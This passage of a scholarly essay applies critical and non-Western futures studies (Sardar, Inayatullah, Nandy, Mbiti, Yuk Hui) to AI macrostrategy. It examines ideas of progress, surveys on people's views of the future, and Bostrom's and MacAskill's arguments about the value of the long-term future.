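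Sardar wants people outside the West to recover their traditions and also to have the "imaginative capacity to think traditions forward", as Alena Kulinich of Seoul National University explains. He thinks Muslims should reinterpret Islam for every period and not try to copy the first Muslim state in detail. Inayatullah and Boxwell add that by "the West" he means a worldview and a set of practices, not a race, so an Asian country can be Western in many ways. This definition helps him answer the charge that he divides the world into blocs, but it also makes his thesis harder to test, because he can count any Malaysian who is enthusiastic about technology as Western.

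### Used futures and stolen futures

As early as 1975, the American futurist Jim Dator described the future as a place that could be colonised. Inayatullah calls a future that one society takes over from another a "used future". Governments and citizens often adopt such futures willingly, which makes them hard to recognise. A country's officials can write an ambitious national plan entirely by themselves and still be pursuing a future designed for another country.

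Some of these images come from fiction. Milojevic and Inayatullah (2003), in *Futures Dreaming*, argue that Western science fiction presents itself as universal although it reflects one culture's belief that technological progress creates the good society. They think non-Western writers care more about the spiritual and about perfecting the self. That contrast is hard to maintain today, when one of the world's best-known science fiction novels is *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese book about physics and an alien invasion. Still, if Brennan is right that many people in AI spent their teenage years reading science fiction, it matters which science fiction they read.

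The Indian political psychologist Ashis Nandy makes the stronger accusation of "the theft of distinctive futures". If all countries develop along one path and some are further along it, a poor country's future already exists in a rich one. Nandy's forecast for India, in the headline of Firstpost's *Ashis Nandy on future of India*, was "A poor man's America, with shrinkage of liberties". According to Asia Society's *Another Future for Asia*, which announces one of his talks, people in colonial times could still think of Asian societies as having diverse but compatible futures. A single idea of development later replaced these, and even symbolic dissent from it came to look dangerous.

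People can exclude other futures without banning them, simply by classifying them as backward. Nandy (2006), in *Visions That do not Reproduce Another Nightmare*, blames a kind of universalism that ranks the adult above the child, the masculine above the feminine and the modern above the traditional. Someone who thinks this way can regard a village economy as an early stage of a city economy, just as a child is an early stage of an adult, and so will not ask what the villagers might want it to become.

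Amodei's hope that sub-Saharan Africa could soon reach China's current income per person fits this pattern, since it uses one country's present to measure another region's future. But it would be patronising to conclude that Africans ought not to want that income. Higher incomes pay for medicine, and people who choose a future that others reached first have not had their own stolen. To show theft, Nandy would need to show that people had other futures in mind and lost them without much choice.

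Nandy trusts myth more than academic history, which he accuses in *My Vision of the Future* (2022) of monopolising memory and offering people a tamed version of their past. Himal Southasian's *Pitfalls of hollow hope*, a review of his book *Time Treks*, objects that the distinction between myth and history is unclear, because the best historians have always interpreted the past in the light of present needs. A country also can't recover its own future just by rejecting the West's. The literary scholar Lydia Liu, drawing on Nandy, observes that Hindu nationalism and state-sponsored Confucianism are still reactions to the West, so the West continues to determine what their supporters can imagine.

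### Causal layered analysis

*Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) turned this kind of criticism into a method for workshops, in which participants discuss a claim or problem at four levels. The first, the "litany", consists of the trends and alarms in the news, which tend to make people feel helpless or demand government action. The second, systems, covers the economic, political and historical causes that policy reports usually discuss. The third is the worldview that makes some causes and solutions seem relevant and others not. The fourth and deepest is the myth or metaphor that gives the worldview its emotional force.

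Participants in a 1993 workshop in Thailand discussed traffic in Bangkok. At the level of the litany, they suggested hiring transport consultants. At the level of systems, they blamed a shortage of roads and proposed building more. At the level of worldview, they questioned both Thailand's model of growth, which drew people into the capital, and the belief that city people were better than country people. They proposed spreading the economy out so that fewer people would have to move. At the last level, they discussed what it meant to be Thai, and whether self-reliance and farming could be part of the answer. They traced their admiration for big cities to colonialism, but Thailand was never a European colony, so a used future can evidently spread without conquest.

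Inayatullah wants people to go down through the layers to find new options and then come back up to work out policies. He does not consider the deepest layer the most important. People who stay there may end up with better categories but no wiser policies.

### One sentence at four levels

The method can be applied to a sentence that sums up much of AI macrostrategy: "Humanity must survive the transition to superintelligence to reach its potential."

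News coverage presents this as dates and odds. Readers learn that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in 2027, or that an expert gives a certain probability of extinction. QOSHE's *Deep thinking needed on AI, not shallow predictions* (2026) describes the contradictory predictions that outsiders hear, with technology executives promising transformation, union leaders warning of job losses, and researchers debating existential risk. Most readers can do little with such numbers except worry or hope that somebody is dealing with the problem.

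Macrostrategists mostly work at the level of systems. They study how companies compete, why the United States and China distrust each other, how AI speeds up AI research and how training can produce goals that nobody intended. Their remedies include safety research, inspections and a treaty. Conventional scenario planning also works at this level. For *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and combined the main uncertainties into five scenarios, including one in which AI capabilities stop improving. This widens the range of outcomes considered, and a critical futurist would then look for what stays the same in all five.

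At the level of worldview, one examines the words. Inayatullah asks why demographers study a "population" and not a community, and one can ask similar questions about this sentence. Its subject is "humanity", as if eight billion people were a single agent. "Transition" implies a definite other side. "Potential" suggests that the species has something in it still to be realised, and that the present is valuable partly as a step towards it. A person could instead speak of peoples with obligations to one another and to their ancestors, and ask whether those obligations had been kept. One can also ask who gains from the wording. If everyone's potential depends on getting through one technical transition, the people who understand the technology become very important.

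The underlying story is about a dangerous journey, in which a people must cross a desert or a sea to reach the land promised to them. People who believe this story will accept hardship on the way, look for a good leader, and have little patience with anyone who asks whether they should have set out.

The sentence could be rebuilt from many other stories, and Islam offers one. In Sardar's account, the world is a trust from God, and men and women are its trustees (*khalifa*), who will each answer in the Hereafter for what they did with it. They are supposed to act with knowledge and justice, consult one another and consider the public interest. The rebuilt sentence might then read, "People hold the world in trust, and may build superintelligence only if they can answer for what it does."

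| Level | Survival and potential | Trusteeship |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | When will superintelligence arrive, and will we survive it? | Who is taking risks with what belongs to everyone? |
| System | Rivals are racing and need inspections and a treaty. | Builders do not have to consult the people they endanger, and the law should make them. |
| Worldview | Humanity has a potential that technology can help it reach. | People are responsible for a world they do not own. |
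| Myth | A dangerous journey to a promised land | A trustee who must give an account |

Much of the advice stays the same. A trustee would still want a treaty and want to prevent extinction, but could regard Grba's fair society with no further major advances as a success. The rules of the trust would also require a trustee to consult people, even if time were short. A strategist who starts from survival and potential might consult people in Lagos because their support would make a treaty more stable, but could skip this if time were short.

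The rebuilt sentence uses a religious idea to repair a secular strategy, which is what Sardar accused Capra of doing. A strategist who uses the word "trustee" but leaves out God and the Hereafter has removed the one to whom trustees must answer. Muslims also disagree about what the trust requires, and some might argue that a good trustee would develop the gift of intelligence as far as possible. Only a discussion among people who hold the belief could settle what it implies about AI.

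People can also find more than one myth behind the same hope. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, the futurist John Smart writes of the present transition with AI: "It is not a cage; it is a chrysalis." A caterpillar doesn't decide what to become, and a healthy one turns into only one kind of adult. A person who thinks of AI this way will probably be calmer than one who thinks of a sea crossing, where ships can sink. The method has no firm rule for deciding which image underlies the original sentence. Inayatullah would not mind, because he thinks arguing about what belongs in which layer defeats the purpose.

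### Disputes among futurists

The journal *Futures* published Sardar's article in 1993 together with a response by Inayatullah, *Colluding and colliding with the orientalists*. The two remained allies, and Inayatullah later helped edit a collection of Sardar's work. In 1998 Inayatullah cited Sardar's article, which divides futurists into colonisers and colonised, as one of several useful maps of the field. Others divided the field by method or by how probable and desirable a future was.

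Slaughter, whose study guide Sardar had criticised, later accepted much of the criticism and made some of the same complaints, but he did not change his sources very much. In *Beyond the Mundane*, Slaughter (2004) finds that the Millennium Project, an annual survey of global problems, centres on the United States and almost ignores culture. He also discusses "the long boom", an American scenario in which technology enriches nearly every region except Africa. But to explain what a technological view of the mind leaves out, he draws on the American philosopher John Searle and on Schumacher, whom Sardar had called an infant as a mystic.

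Sardar's own work has also been criticized as Western. In 2010 he described the present as "postnormal times", a period when old certainties are dying, new ones have not yet appeared and "very few things seem to make sense". He identified its signs as complexity, chaos and contradictions. The following year Rakesh Kapoor objected that this was a Western concept that did not fit India and other emerging economies. The objection has some force, because times can seem postnormal only to people who thought earlier times were normal, and many Indians had little reason to think so. Another critic, Sam Cole, complained that Sardar had chosen the three signs for their alliteration, not because of evidence.

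Sardar may still be right about the bibliographies, but Kapoor's point shows that someone who comes from outside the West, or who has criticised it for decades, can still mistake their own surroundings for the world. Nandy had warned that "yesterday's dissent is often today's establishment". Sardar and John Sweeney later developed the "three tomorrows", a planning method meant to make more room for pluralism and for ignorance about the future, though Sardar has kept the word "postnormal".

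Causal layered analysis has its own difficulty with translation. In *Myth in CLA*, Kai-jie Tang reports that Chinese has two usual words for "myth", one meaning stories about gods and the other meaning confused thoughts. Inayatullah means neither. Tang showed a list of Inayatullah's myths, such as "Doctor knows best", to five Taiwanese friends with postgraduate degrees. Four could not see how the examples related to myth, and the fifth said she was using the Western sense of the word. The sample is small and informal, but the problem is plausible.

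Tang suggests replacing "myth" with two ideas, core beliefs and heroic myths. He illustrates the second with a man who disarmed a knife attacker on a train in Taichung in 2024 and later said he had thought of Himmel, the hero of a Japanese cartoon series. So the deepest layer need not contain anything ancient or even local, and it would be a mistake to assume that people live by the myths an encyclopedia lists for their country.

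### Which assumptions are false?

Inayatullah accepts that a person can learn what a forecast assumes and still not know whether to believe it. He writes that "truth claims are eschewed" in the critical approach, and says of the results of causal layered analysis that "Answers are neither right nor wrong." He also warns that people who keep uncovering new layers may fall into a "paralysis of action".

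Studying people's metaphors, like polling them, cannot settle whether predictions about AI are correct, which is a serious limitation. Slaughter's treatment of the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows how a critic can go wrong. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that growing computing power would soon produce artificial intelligence and that people would copy their minds into machines. Slaughter was right that Kurzweil hardly asked whether anyone needed or wanted this. But he also dismissed the whole prediction as a "late-industrial fantasy" from the closed world of high technology, and pointed out that a chess computer only follows rules. Nobody has copied a mind into a machine, and philosophers still argue about whether computers understand anything, but Kurzweil was much closer to the truth than Slaughter about what computers would be able to do. Slaughter rejected the forecast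 because of Kurzweil's narrow background, which was only a reason to check it.

Inayatullah replies that the method was never meant to be used alone. He recommends combining it with forecasting and with exercises in which people describe the future they want, and he says that using it does not mean rejecting empirical evidence. Combined in this way, it can identify assumptions for other methods to test. For example, historians can examine whether all societies develop along one path, and surveys can help show whether people want what macrostrategists call humanity's potential.

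Sardar does not give up on truth, although critics of Western science often borrow from postmodernism, which doubts all claims to objective truth. *Do Not Adjust Your Mind* (Sardar, 1993) questions the postmodern idea that nothing can be verified as real, and Sardar came to regard postmodernism as another form of Western domination. A people who say that outsiders took their land need this to be true, because they gain nothing if it is only one story among others.

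Recent writers on AI have mostly used these ideas to argue about who should imagine the future. Phar (2026), in *Why the world must take futures studies seriously*, describes work by Sardar and Mirza Sarajklic that calls for "indigenous foresight", in which people study their own possible futures instead of watching others' forecasts come true. He presents this as a defence against digital colonialism. The QOSHE article recommends that policymakers focus less on predictions and more on the conditions that shape how people use AI. This is sensible for schools and hospitals, where much depends on local decisions. It would help less with a system like Agent-4, because a country could manage its own use of AI well and still be harmed by a system that a company built elsewhere.

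The people whose assumptions most need examining may also find it hardest to examine them. Inayatullah found a workshop with senior managers at an Australian university the least satisfying of his early workshops. The subject was a cut in government funding, and he tried to get the managers to rethink money itself. He writes that they could hardly step outside the usual administrative way of talking because their jobs and futures depended on it. Staff who hold shares in their AI company would be in much the same position if asked to imagine a good future without superintelligence.

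## Progress and the direction of history

Somebody who believes in progress may believe any of four things:

- History has a direction, meaning that societies change in a consistent way over the centuries.
- The direction is improvement.
- Technology is the main cause of the change.
- All societies follow one path, and some are further along it than others.

A person can accept some of these ideas and reject the rest. A pessimist may think that history has a direction, but toward something worse. A Victorian missionary could believe that all societies follow one path and that Christianity, much more than machinery, would move them along it. Altman's account of humanity's rise from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age contains all four ideas.

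People often describe progress as a Western idea. Farsight's *Faith in Progress Has Lost its Footing* says the idea was born in the West and suggests that it may now be dying there. The sociologist Robert Nisbet, in *Confusion Over the Meanings of Progress*, thinks the idea is much older than the modern West, and rejects as a misconception the claim that ancient and Christian writers could not have thought of it. This disagreement over who had the idea first leaves open who believes in progress today and how much of the idea macrostrategists need.

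### A direction or a point of no return

Macrostrategists do not need to claim that history has a direction, only the weaker claim that it can change permanently. Even if human affairs have drifted aimlessly for ten thousand years, a superintelligence could still kill everyone next year or permanently impose one set of values.

Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that longtermists have abandoned the modern idea of progress. That idea, which spread through Western thought in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, treats the present as one stage in a long development, evident in the past, that will lead to something better. Longtermists see the present as uniquely important and dangerous, and the better future as something people could lose. Kessler quotes Ord's picture of humanity edging along "a crumbling ledge on the brink of a precipice".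 Longtermists also do not share what the historian François Hartog calls "presentism", a mood in which people see catastrophe ahead and can imagine no other change from the present. They think this generation can still prevent the catastrophe.

Kessler is right about this, and the point rebuts the charge that macrostrategists have a complacent faith in progress. MacAskill would have little reason to work on improving the future if he expected it to improve by itself. Some technology executives whom Kessler groups with the longtermists are closer to the old view. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thinks humanity must either spread through space and grow to a trillion people or accept "stasis and rationing" on Earth. He does not consider that people who stayed on Earth might keep changing in other ways.

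Kessler's own complaint is about how longtermists treat the past. Believers in progress at least needed the past as evidence, but Kessler writes that longtermists look for their evidence in projections of the future. Past suffering seems tiny next to the enormous number of lives they project. Bostrom once called earlier disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and Kessler takes this to include the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade.

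Kessler's remedy comes from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who attacked the idea of progress in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. Benjamin wanted to recover the people and events that triumphant histories leave out. One of Kessler's examples is the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where slave labour produced wealth that went to All Souls College in Oxford. Philosophers in Oxford who ask how to divide the resources of space could begin by examining how Oxford acquired some of its wealth.

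This goes too far as a description of method, since forecasters use the past all the time. Lifland and colleagues, for example, extrapolate from years of measured improvement in AI. Kessler has a better case about the past as a source of debts. Someone who judges an action only by its effect on the future can judge whether compensation for slavery is useful, but can't account for the idea that it is owed whatever its effects.

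Other traditions differ more sharply from the modern idea of progress. Milojevic and Inayatullah contrast the "forward time" of Western science fiction with futures that are cyclical, spiral or ancestral. In cyclical time the same conditions return, as in *samsara*, the cycle of birth and rebirth in Hindu and Buddhist thought. In spiral time familiar situations also return, but with some change each time. People who think of time as ancestral look to those who came before them to learn where they should go.

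Some people believe that a perfect society has already existed. Milojevic and Inayatullah mention the community that the Prophet Muhammad led, where rulers consulted the people, and Rama Rajya, the mythical kingdom of the Hindu god Rama. They add that people who look back to such a society are still concerned with the future, because they want to restore that society.

Such a person would have good reason to fear extinction and value lock-in. If a dictator with loyal AI systems could rule forever, nobody could restore a just society from the past or build a new one. A strict believer in cycles, however, might expect the dictatorship to fall, as all the others have. The fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun thought dynasties lasted only a few generations because the solidarity that had brought them to power wore away once they were comfortable.

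Ibn Khaldun's theory of why dynasties fall is a serious objection to lock-in, but it is a claim about causes, so one can argue about it like any other prediction. A ruler whose AI systems stayed loyal would not depend on anyone's solidarity. If that is correct, the theory that explains the fall of past dynasties also explains why such a ruler's dynasty might survive.

### Mbiti's account of African time

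The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti made a much stronger claim in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), writing that for Africans time has "a long past, a present, and virtually no future". According to Lauer's *African and Non-African Time* (2013), Mbiti thought that Africans traditionally included in the future only what was already under way or bound to happen, such as the next harvest or the duties of kinship. He believed that missionaries had then introduced the idea of a distant future through their languages and their teaching about the end of the world. He suspected that the difficult adjustment to this idea was one cause of political instability in African countries.

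If Mbiti was right, AI macrostrategists are asking a question about the far future that would make little sense within the traditions of more than a billion people. But his linguistic evidence came from two Kenyan languages, Kikamba and Gikuyu, whose verb forms he thought reached no more than about two years ahead. Verb forms may be a poor guide to how far ahead people can think, since English verbs have no future ending and English speakers write about the next trillion years.

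Some of Mbiti's sharpest critics are African philosophers. *From an African Ontology to an African Epistemology* (Òkè, 2005) summarises several of them. Kwame Gyekye replied that the Akan people of Ghana, to whom he belonged, certainly have a concept of the future, and that Mbiti had generalised from a very small part of Africa. Gyekye and D. A. Masolo pointed out that people who believe in an eternal God already have an idea of endless time. Segun Gbadegesin objected that Mbiti only reported a communal outlook and never evaluated it.

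Òkè thinks the argument about God fails, because someone could believe that the future exists for God and still say that human beings know nothing of it. He relies more on what people do: they plant crops that take years to yield, arrange who will inherit their property and struggle to get an education, none of which would make sense if they had no concept of the future. Òkè concludes that Africans have the concept but lack "time-discipline". This claim is as sweeping as anything in Mbiti, and he offers no better evidence for it.

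Lauer, who teaches philosophy at the University of Ghana, doubts that beliefs about time explain much behaviour. Someone who arrives an hour late for a meeting is probably thinking about the other people and what the meeting is for, and a worker who keeps arriving late may be resisting a new policy. Lauer thinks foreign experts have mistaken sensible ways of coping with scarce capital and bad infrastructure for a defect in African thought.

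She is just as critical of the flattering version. The organiser of a 1996 conference in Dakar asked whether Africans' "concrete sense of time" might correct the Western delusion that technology can produce limitless growth. The question relies on the same contrast between Africans and everyone else as Mbiti's remarks about instability. A critic of longtermism who presents African time as a wiser alternative would make the same mistake. Such a critic would do better to name a particular people and show what they believe.

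### Better, worse or balanced

Macrostrategists also do not need to assume that life has been improving over the course of history. The case for preventing a catastrophe in 2030 would be just as strong if life had been getting worse for centuries. Longtermists do need to assume that future generations would probably have good lives, because they count the loss of those generations as a large part of what would make extinction bad.

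Many people expect a better future, including in places critics of progress might overlook. For *Beliefs about a brighter future for all humanity as an evolutionary adaptation*, Haas, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked 18,981 people in 68 countries how well humanity would be doing in 1,000 years compared with today. According to the University of Georgia's *Countries with higher disease risk think more positively about the future*, people in Angola, Vietnam and Venezuela tended to expect a higher quality of life for humanity, and Americans were somewhat optimistic. People in France, Germany, Britain and South Korea expected quality of life to be about the same as now.

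Haas and colleagues found that people were more hopeful in countries that had more disease in the past, even after allowing for wealth, climate and population density. They suggest that hope evolved as a way of coping with disease. A correlation between countries is weak evidence for that, since these countries have much else in common, including, in many cases, a history of foreign rule. The pattern is more useful here than the explanation, because it implies that an Oxford philosopher's hope for a splendid far future may be more widely shared in Luanda than in Britain.

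The survey also bears on Mbiti's claim. Most Angolans speak Bantu languages, as do the Kenyans he studied, and Angolan participants could say what they expected in a thousand years. Mbiti might have replied that schools and churches had taught them to think that way by then. His account of how people thought in the past could then still be right, but the far future would no longer be an unfamiliar subject.

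People in rich countries are gloomy about the nearer future too. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Restoring Human Progress* (2025) reports that in every G7 country most people expect the next generation to inherit a worse world, while far fewer people in emerging economies are so pessimistic. The institute plausibly links this difference to growth, though it has an interest in doing so because it campaigns for both growth and climate action. Belief in the future follows a country's growth over twenty years or more, but hardly follows growth over a few years. People's faith in progress may therefore depend more on what has happened in their own and their parents' lifetimes than on their ancestors' cosmology.

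A forecast for a thousand years ahead may express little more than a general mood, and it tells us nothing about how people think history works. Bain, Bongiorno and colleagues (2023), in *Worldviews about change*, asked about that more directly. They distinguished five views that ordinary people might hold:

- Progress: society gets better over time.
- Golden Age: society has declined from a better past.
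- Endless Cycle: things swing back and forth without lasting change.
- Maintenance: society should stay as it is.
- Balance: society should avoid extremes and return to a moderate state.

In the last of their five studies, 2,140 people in the United States, Australia, Chile, Peru, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Russia and Spain rated statements expressing these views and could agree with several at once. Balance was generally the most popular view and Golden Age generally the least. Progress was about as popular as Balance only in India and Russia, which Bain and colleagues tentatively attribute to rapid economic development.

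The researchers had expected the idea of an endless cycle to be popular in China because of its place in Chinese philosophy, but Chinese participants preferred Maintenance. This suggests that a country's classical texts are a poor guide to what people there think now.

Balance may have done well partly because of how the researchers worded the statements. Those about progress mostly described how the world is changing, while those about balance mostly gave advice, such as "everything in moderation", and few people object to moderation. Researchers can also use the scores only to compare how people in each country ranked the five views, not how strongly different countries held each one. None of the ten places is in Africa or the Middle East.

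Even so, macrostrategists should notice that the most popular view was one they seldom start from. Someone who values balance might ask how much change a society can absorb in a decade, even when growth is fast but carefully managed, as in *AI 2040*.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that a single book or scenario can easily take over how a reader imagines the future. Bain and colleagues tried to change people's worldviews with parables, expanding and shrinking shapes, and summaries of philosophy, and none of these worked. They think powerful people repeating a message for years might do better. If they are right, a technology company's chief executive would have a better chance of changing people's worldviews than *AI 2027* would.

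Other psychologists have found that people expect improvement in one respect and decline in another. Kashima, Bain and Haslam (2009), in *Folk theory of social change*, describe a common belief that industrialisation turns close communities into societies where people deal with each other mainly through markets. Kashima, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Globalization and folk theory of social change*, describe it as the belief that people in traditional communities are trustworthy but unsophisticated, while people in modern societies are more sophisticated but less warm-hearted. Bain, Kroonenberg and Kashima (2015), in *Cultural Beliefs About Societal Change*, reanalysed the answers of 320 people in China, Australia and Japan and found this pattern in all three countries, though not equally strongly.

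The belief may well be false, and Kashima, Bain and Haslam note that it fits badly with research on the effects of industrialisation in different cultures. But people who hold it will judge a scenario by whether neighbours still help each other when machines do it better and nobody needs a job, as well as by its cures and economic growth. The happier ending of *AI 2027* contains a lot about competence and very little about warmth. A macrostrategist who took the belief seriously would at least try to find out which of the two is likely to decline, and whether anything could protect it.

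### Technology as the cause

AI macrostrategy largely depends on the claim that technology drives history, at least for the coming decades. If AI were going to change the world no more than the fax machine did, macrostrategists would have little to study. They do not have to believe that the changes will be good. In one ending of *AI 2027*, everyone dies because the technology is extremely capable.

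The Consilience Project, which publishes essays about threats to civilisation, considers the belief that technology brings improvement immature. One of its examples is leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The additive also spread lead, a poison that damages children's brains. The last country to ban leaded petrol did so in 2021. The Consilience Project counts a change as progress only if people have identified its side effects and dealt with them as far as they reasonably can.

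Most macrostrategists could accept that definition, since they fear the side effects of AI more than most people do, but they would disagree about timing. The Consilience Project predicts that ecological and other damage will end civilisation long before people merge with machines or settle other planets. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about 2027, the decisive moment for AI will come much sooner than such a collapse. The example of lead also suggests that a technology can do enormous harm slowly while doing exactly what its makers wanted, a possibility that a forecast of AI takeover can miss.

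Hope in technology also appears outside the West. Milojevic and Inayatullah discuss *Sultana's Dream*, a 1905 story by Rokeya Sakhawat Hossain, a Muslim feminist from what is now Bangladesh. In her Ladyland, men stay in seclusion, minding babies and cooking, while women govern and use education and science to rebuild the country as a great garden. Society improves over time in the story, partly through science, which fits poorly with the two writers' claim that non-Western futures thinking centres on the spirit and the perfect self.

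Hossain differs from Altman mainly in thinking that power has to change hands first. She grew up in a society that kept women out of public life, and in her story science does good because different people are in charge of it. In Altman's essay, the technology itself begins the new age. A macrostrategist who agreed with Hossain would worry about who controls AI even if it were perfectly safe. Many macrostrategists do, but mostly because they fear a dictator, and a society can exclude half its members from every important decision without one.

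### One path or several

The claim that all societies share one path is the weakest of the four. The best survey evidence on it comes from Krys, Capaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Preference for modernization is universal, but expected modernization trajectories are culturally diversified*. They surveyed 2,684 people in Japan, Hong Kong, Poland, Turkey, Brazil, France, Nigeria, the United States and Canada. Most were a convenience sample of students, though seven of the research teams added people from the general population. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how well each of 28 aims, such as gender equality, safety, tradition and military strength, described a good society.

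Krys and colleagues then used a statistical method to draw a map of the aims for each country, and compared the maps. Two aims are close together on a map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

The main axis of the map was much the same everywhere, with an average correlation of 0.77 between countries. The aims at one end, which Krys and colleagues call conventional, were military strength, being stronger than neighbouring countries, population growth, religion and tradition. They call the aims at the other end modernising and sort them into three groups. These groups received average ratings of between 7.5 and 7.7, compared with 5.2 for the conventional aims. People in all nine countries preferred each of the three groups to the conventional aims.

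This is good evidence that ideas of a good society overlap a great deal, but weaker evidence that everyone wants to be modern, because the researchers chose the labels. They counted aims such as harmony, trust, strong families and a balanced life as modernising, so a person who wanted to live in a peaceful village with a good clinic and kind neighbours would count as a moderniser. Students may also care less about religion and tradition than other people in their countries do. And since none of the 28 aims was about technology, the survey does not show whether people think a good society needs much more of it.

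The maps had little in common on the second axis, with an average correlation of 0.23. Krys and colleagues conclude that people in different countries imagine different routes to a good society. Part of the difference may be noise, because a minor axis is harder to measure, and Japan's second axis changed considerably when the researchers added dimensions to its map. But the United States and Canada, which have similar cultures, had a correlation of 0.82, which would be surprising if the axis were mostly noise.

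The United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, education and health, but participants also disagreed when Krys and colleagues asked them which of the three mattered most.

| Most important aim | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic prosperity | France, 9% | Nigeria, 60% |
| Good education | Turkey, 11% | Brazil, 73% |
| Health and long life | Brazil, 13% | Turkey, 56% |

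Someone who believes that all countries develop along one path could partly explain this by saying that Nigerians put prosperity first because they are at an earlier stage, and will think more like the French once they are rich. Turkey and Brazil are harder to explain that way, because both were middle-income countries at the time and their answers were nearly opposite. Their schools and hospitals may have had different problems, or the students may have differed in other ways, but their level of development does not seem to be the reason.

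Research on how values have changed supports a similar conclusion. Krys and colleagues quote the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker, who concluded in 2000 that economic development pushes societies in a common direction, but along "parallel trajectories shaped by their cultural heritages". On that view, Japan can become richer and more secular without becoming more like Sweden.

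The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui thinks people believe history follows a single path partly because they believe there is only one kind of technology. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he accepts that all peoples make tools, but argues that each people's morality and picture of the universe shape what it makes and what the making means. He calls this union of the cosmic, the moral and the technical "cosmotechnics", and thinks there have been many kinds.

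One of Hui's examples is a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book. The butcher has used the same knife for nineteen years without sharpening it, because he guides it through the gaps between the joints. He says he cares about the Dao, the way of things, which goes beyond skill. The lord who is watching takes this as a lesson in how to care for life, rather than in how to improve the knife.

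Hui also describes how, after Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars, Chinese reformers hoped to adopt Western machines while keeping Chinese thought as the foundation. Hui thinks this failed because a country cannot adopt a different kind of technology on that scale and keep its outlook unchanged. He wants people to stop assuming that every country is on a single timeline from the premodern to the modern to a technological singularity. But he does not want China to return to the past, and he is wary of nationalists who might use his argument.

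Hui's argument is hard to test on AI because there has been so little variety in how it is built. Companies in Hangzhou and San Francisco train language models in much the same way, and a misaligned system would be dangerous whatever cosmology its makers held. Hui could answer that he objects to this sameness. His thesis is about what people could build if they thought differently, so it gives little reason to doubt a forecast of what companies will build next year. It is a better objection to the claim that nothing else was ever possible.

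The Opium Wars also suggest a stronger argument for a single path than any theory of progress. Countries may end up on the same path because those that leave it lose wars. OpenBrain and DeepCent race for this reason in *AI 2027*, and neither of their governments has to believe that history leads to something better. A macrostrategist can expect countries to converge for this reason and still regret it.

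The single path becomes a problem when macrostrategists carry it over from their forecasts into their goals. Bostrom does this when he counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, and Amodei comes close when he measures Africa's future by China's income. Most of the case for preventing an AI takeover would hold without assuming a single path, but the advice about what to do afterwards would not. People planning to share the wealth from AI would first have to ask what each country wanted it for, and if the survey is any guide, Nigerians and Brazilians would answer differently. A country might also want better schools and clinics from AI and then want to stop. A treaty like the one in *AI 2040* would have to give that country some assurance that stronger countries would not use their own AI systems to overrule it.

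## Good outcomes and whether more is always better

Many people would call a country a success if it used AI to build good schools and clinics and then stopped, but some macrostrategists would say it had given up nearly all the value it could have achieved. They think most of the future's potential value lies in people who might one day live far from Earth, and that a thousand times as many good lives would be roughly a thousand times as good.

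The evidence is more mixed than critics often suggest when they call the idea that more is always better a Western obsession with growth and say that other cultures prize moderation. One reason is that a person can want only moderate amounts of pleasure without thinking that there could be too many good lives.

### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for the larger future is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It begins with the unused energy of distant suns, which are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with lives worth living, so if humanity delays settling space, some people who could have existed never will.

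He then estimates how many possible lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, each second of delay means losing more than ten trillion possible lives. Including simulated people, who could run on computers powered by the stars, raises the figure to about 10²⁹ lives per second (a 1 followed by 29 zeros).

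Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though this sounds like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

He addresses the argument to utilitarians, who want to bring about as much wellbeing as possible, but he thinks it also applies to anyone who believes that a happy life matters just as much however many other happy people exist and however late it comes. Wellbeing need not mean pleasure, and could include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. A Confucian who thought that the best life was that of a devoted son and an honest official could accept the argument and hope for a galaxy full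 of people living that way. Cultures might disagree, though, about whether wellbeing should be added up across lives.

Bostrom also considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would mean losing an average of about 40 years from each life, which he considers terrible but comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. If they also thought some people alive today might live to enjoy a settled cosmos, they would have a reason to hurry and accept some extra risk. So two people can agree about the dangers of AI but disagree about how fast to build it, because only one of them counts people who might never exist.

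### Two points or seventy-two

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill asks how much better things could go if humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future if it survives would be 10% as good as the best feasible one, the future's expected value is 8% of the best. He says his own views are close to these numbers.

| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
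|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Perfect safety | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential value, then making that future as good as possible would add 36 times as much expected value as guaranteeing survival. Raising its value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival. MacAskill still ranks work on flourishing and work on survival about equally, because flourishing is probably harder to influence.

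This comparison depends almost entirely on the assumption that a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best one. If it would be 80% as good, and the chance of survival were also 80%, perfect safety and perfect flourishing would each add 16 points.

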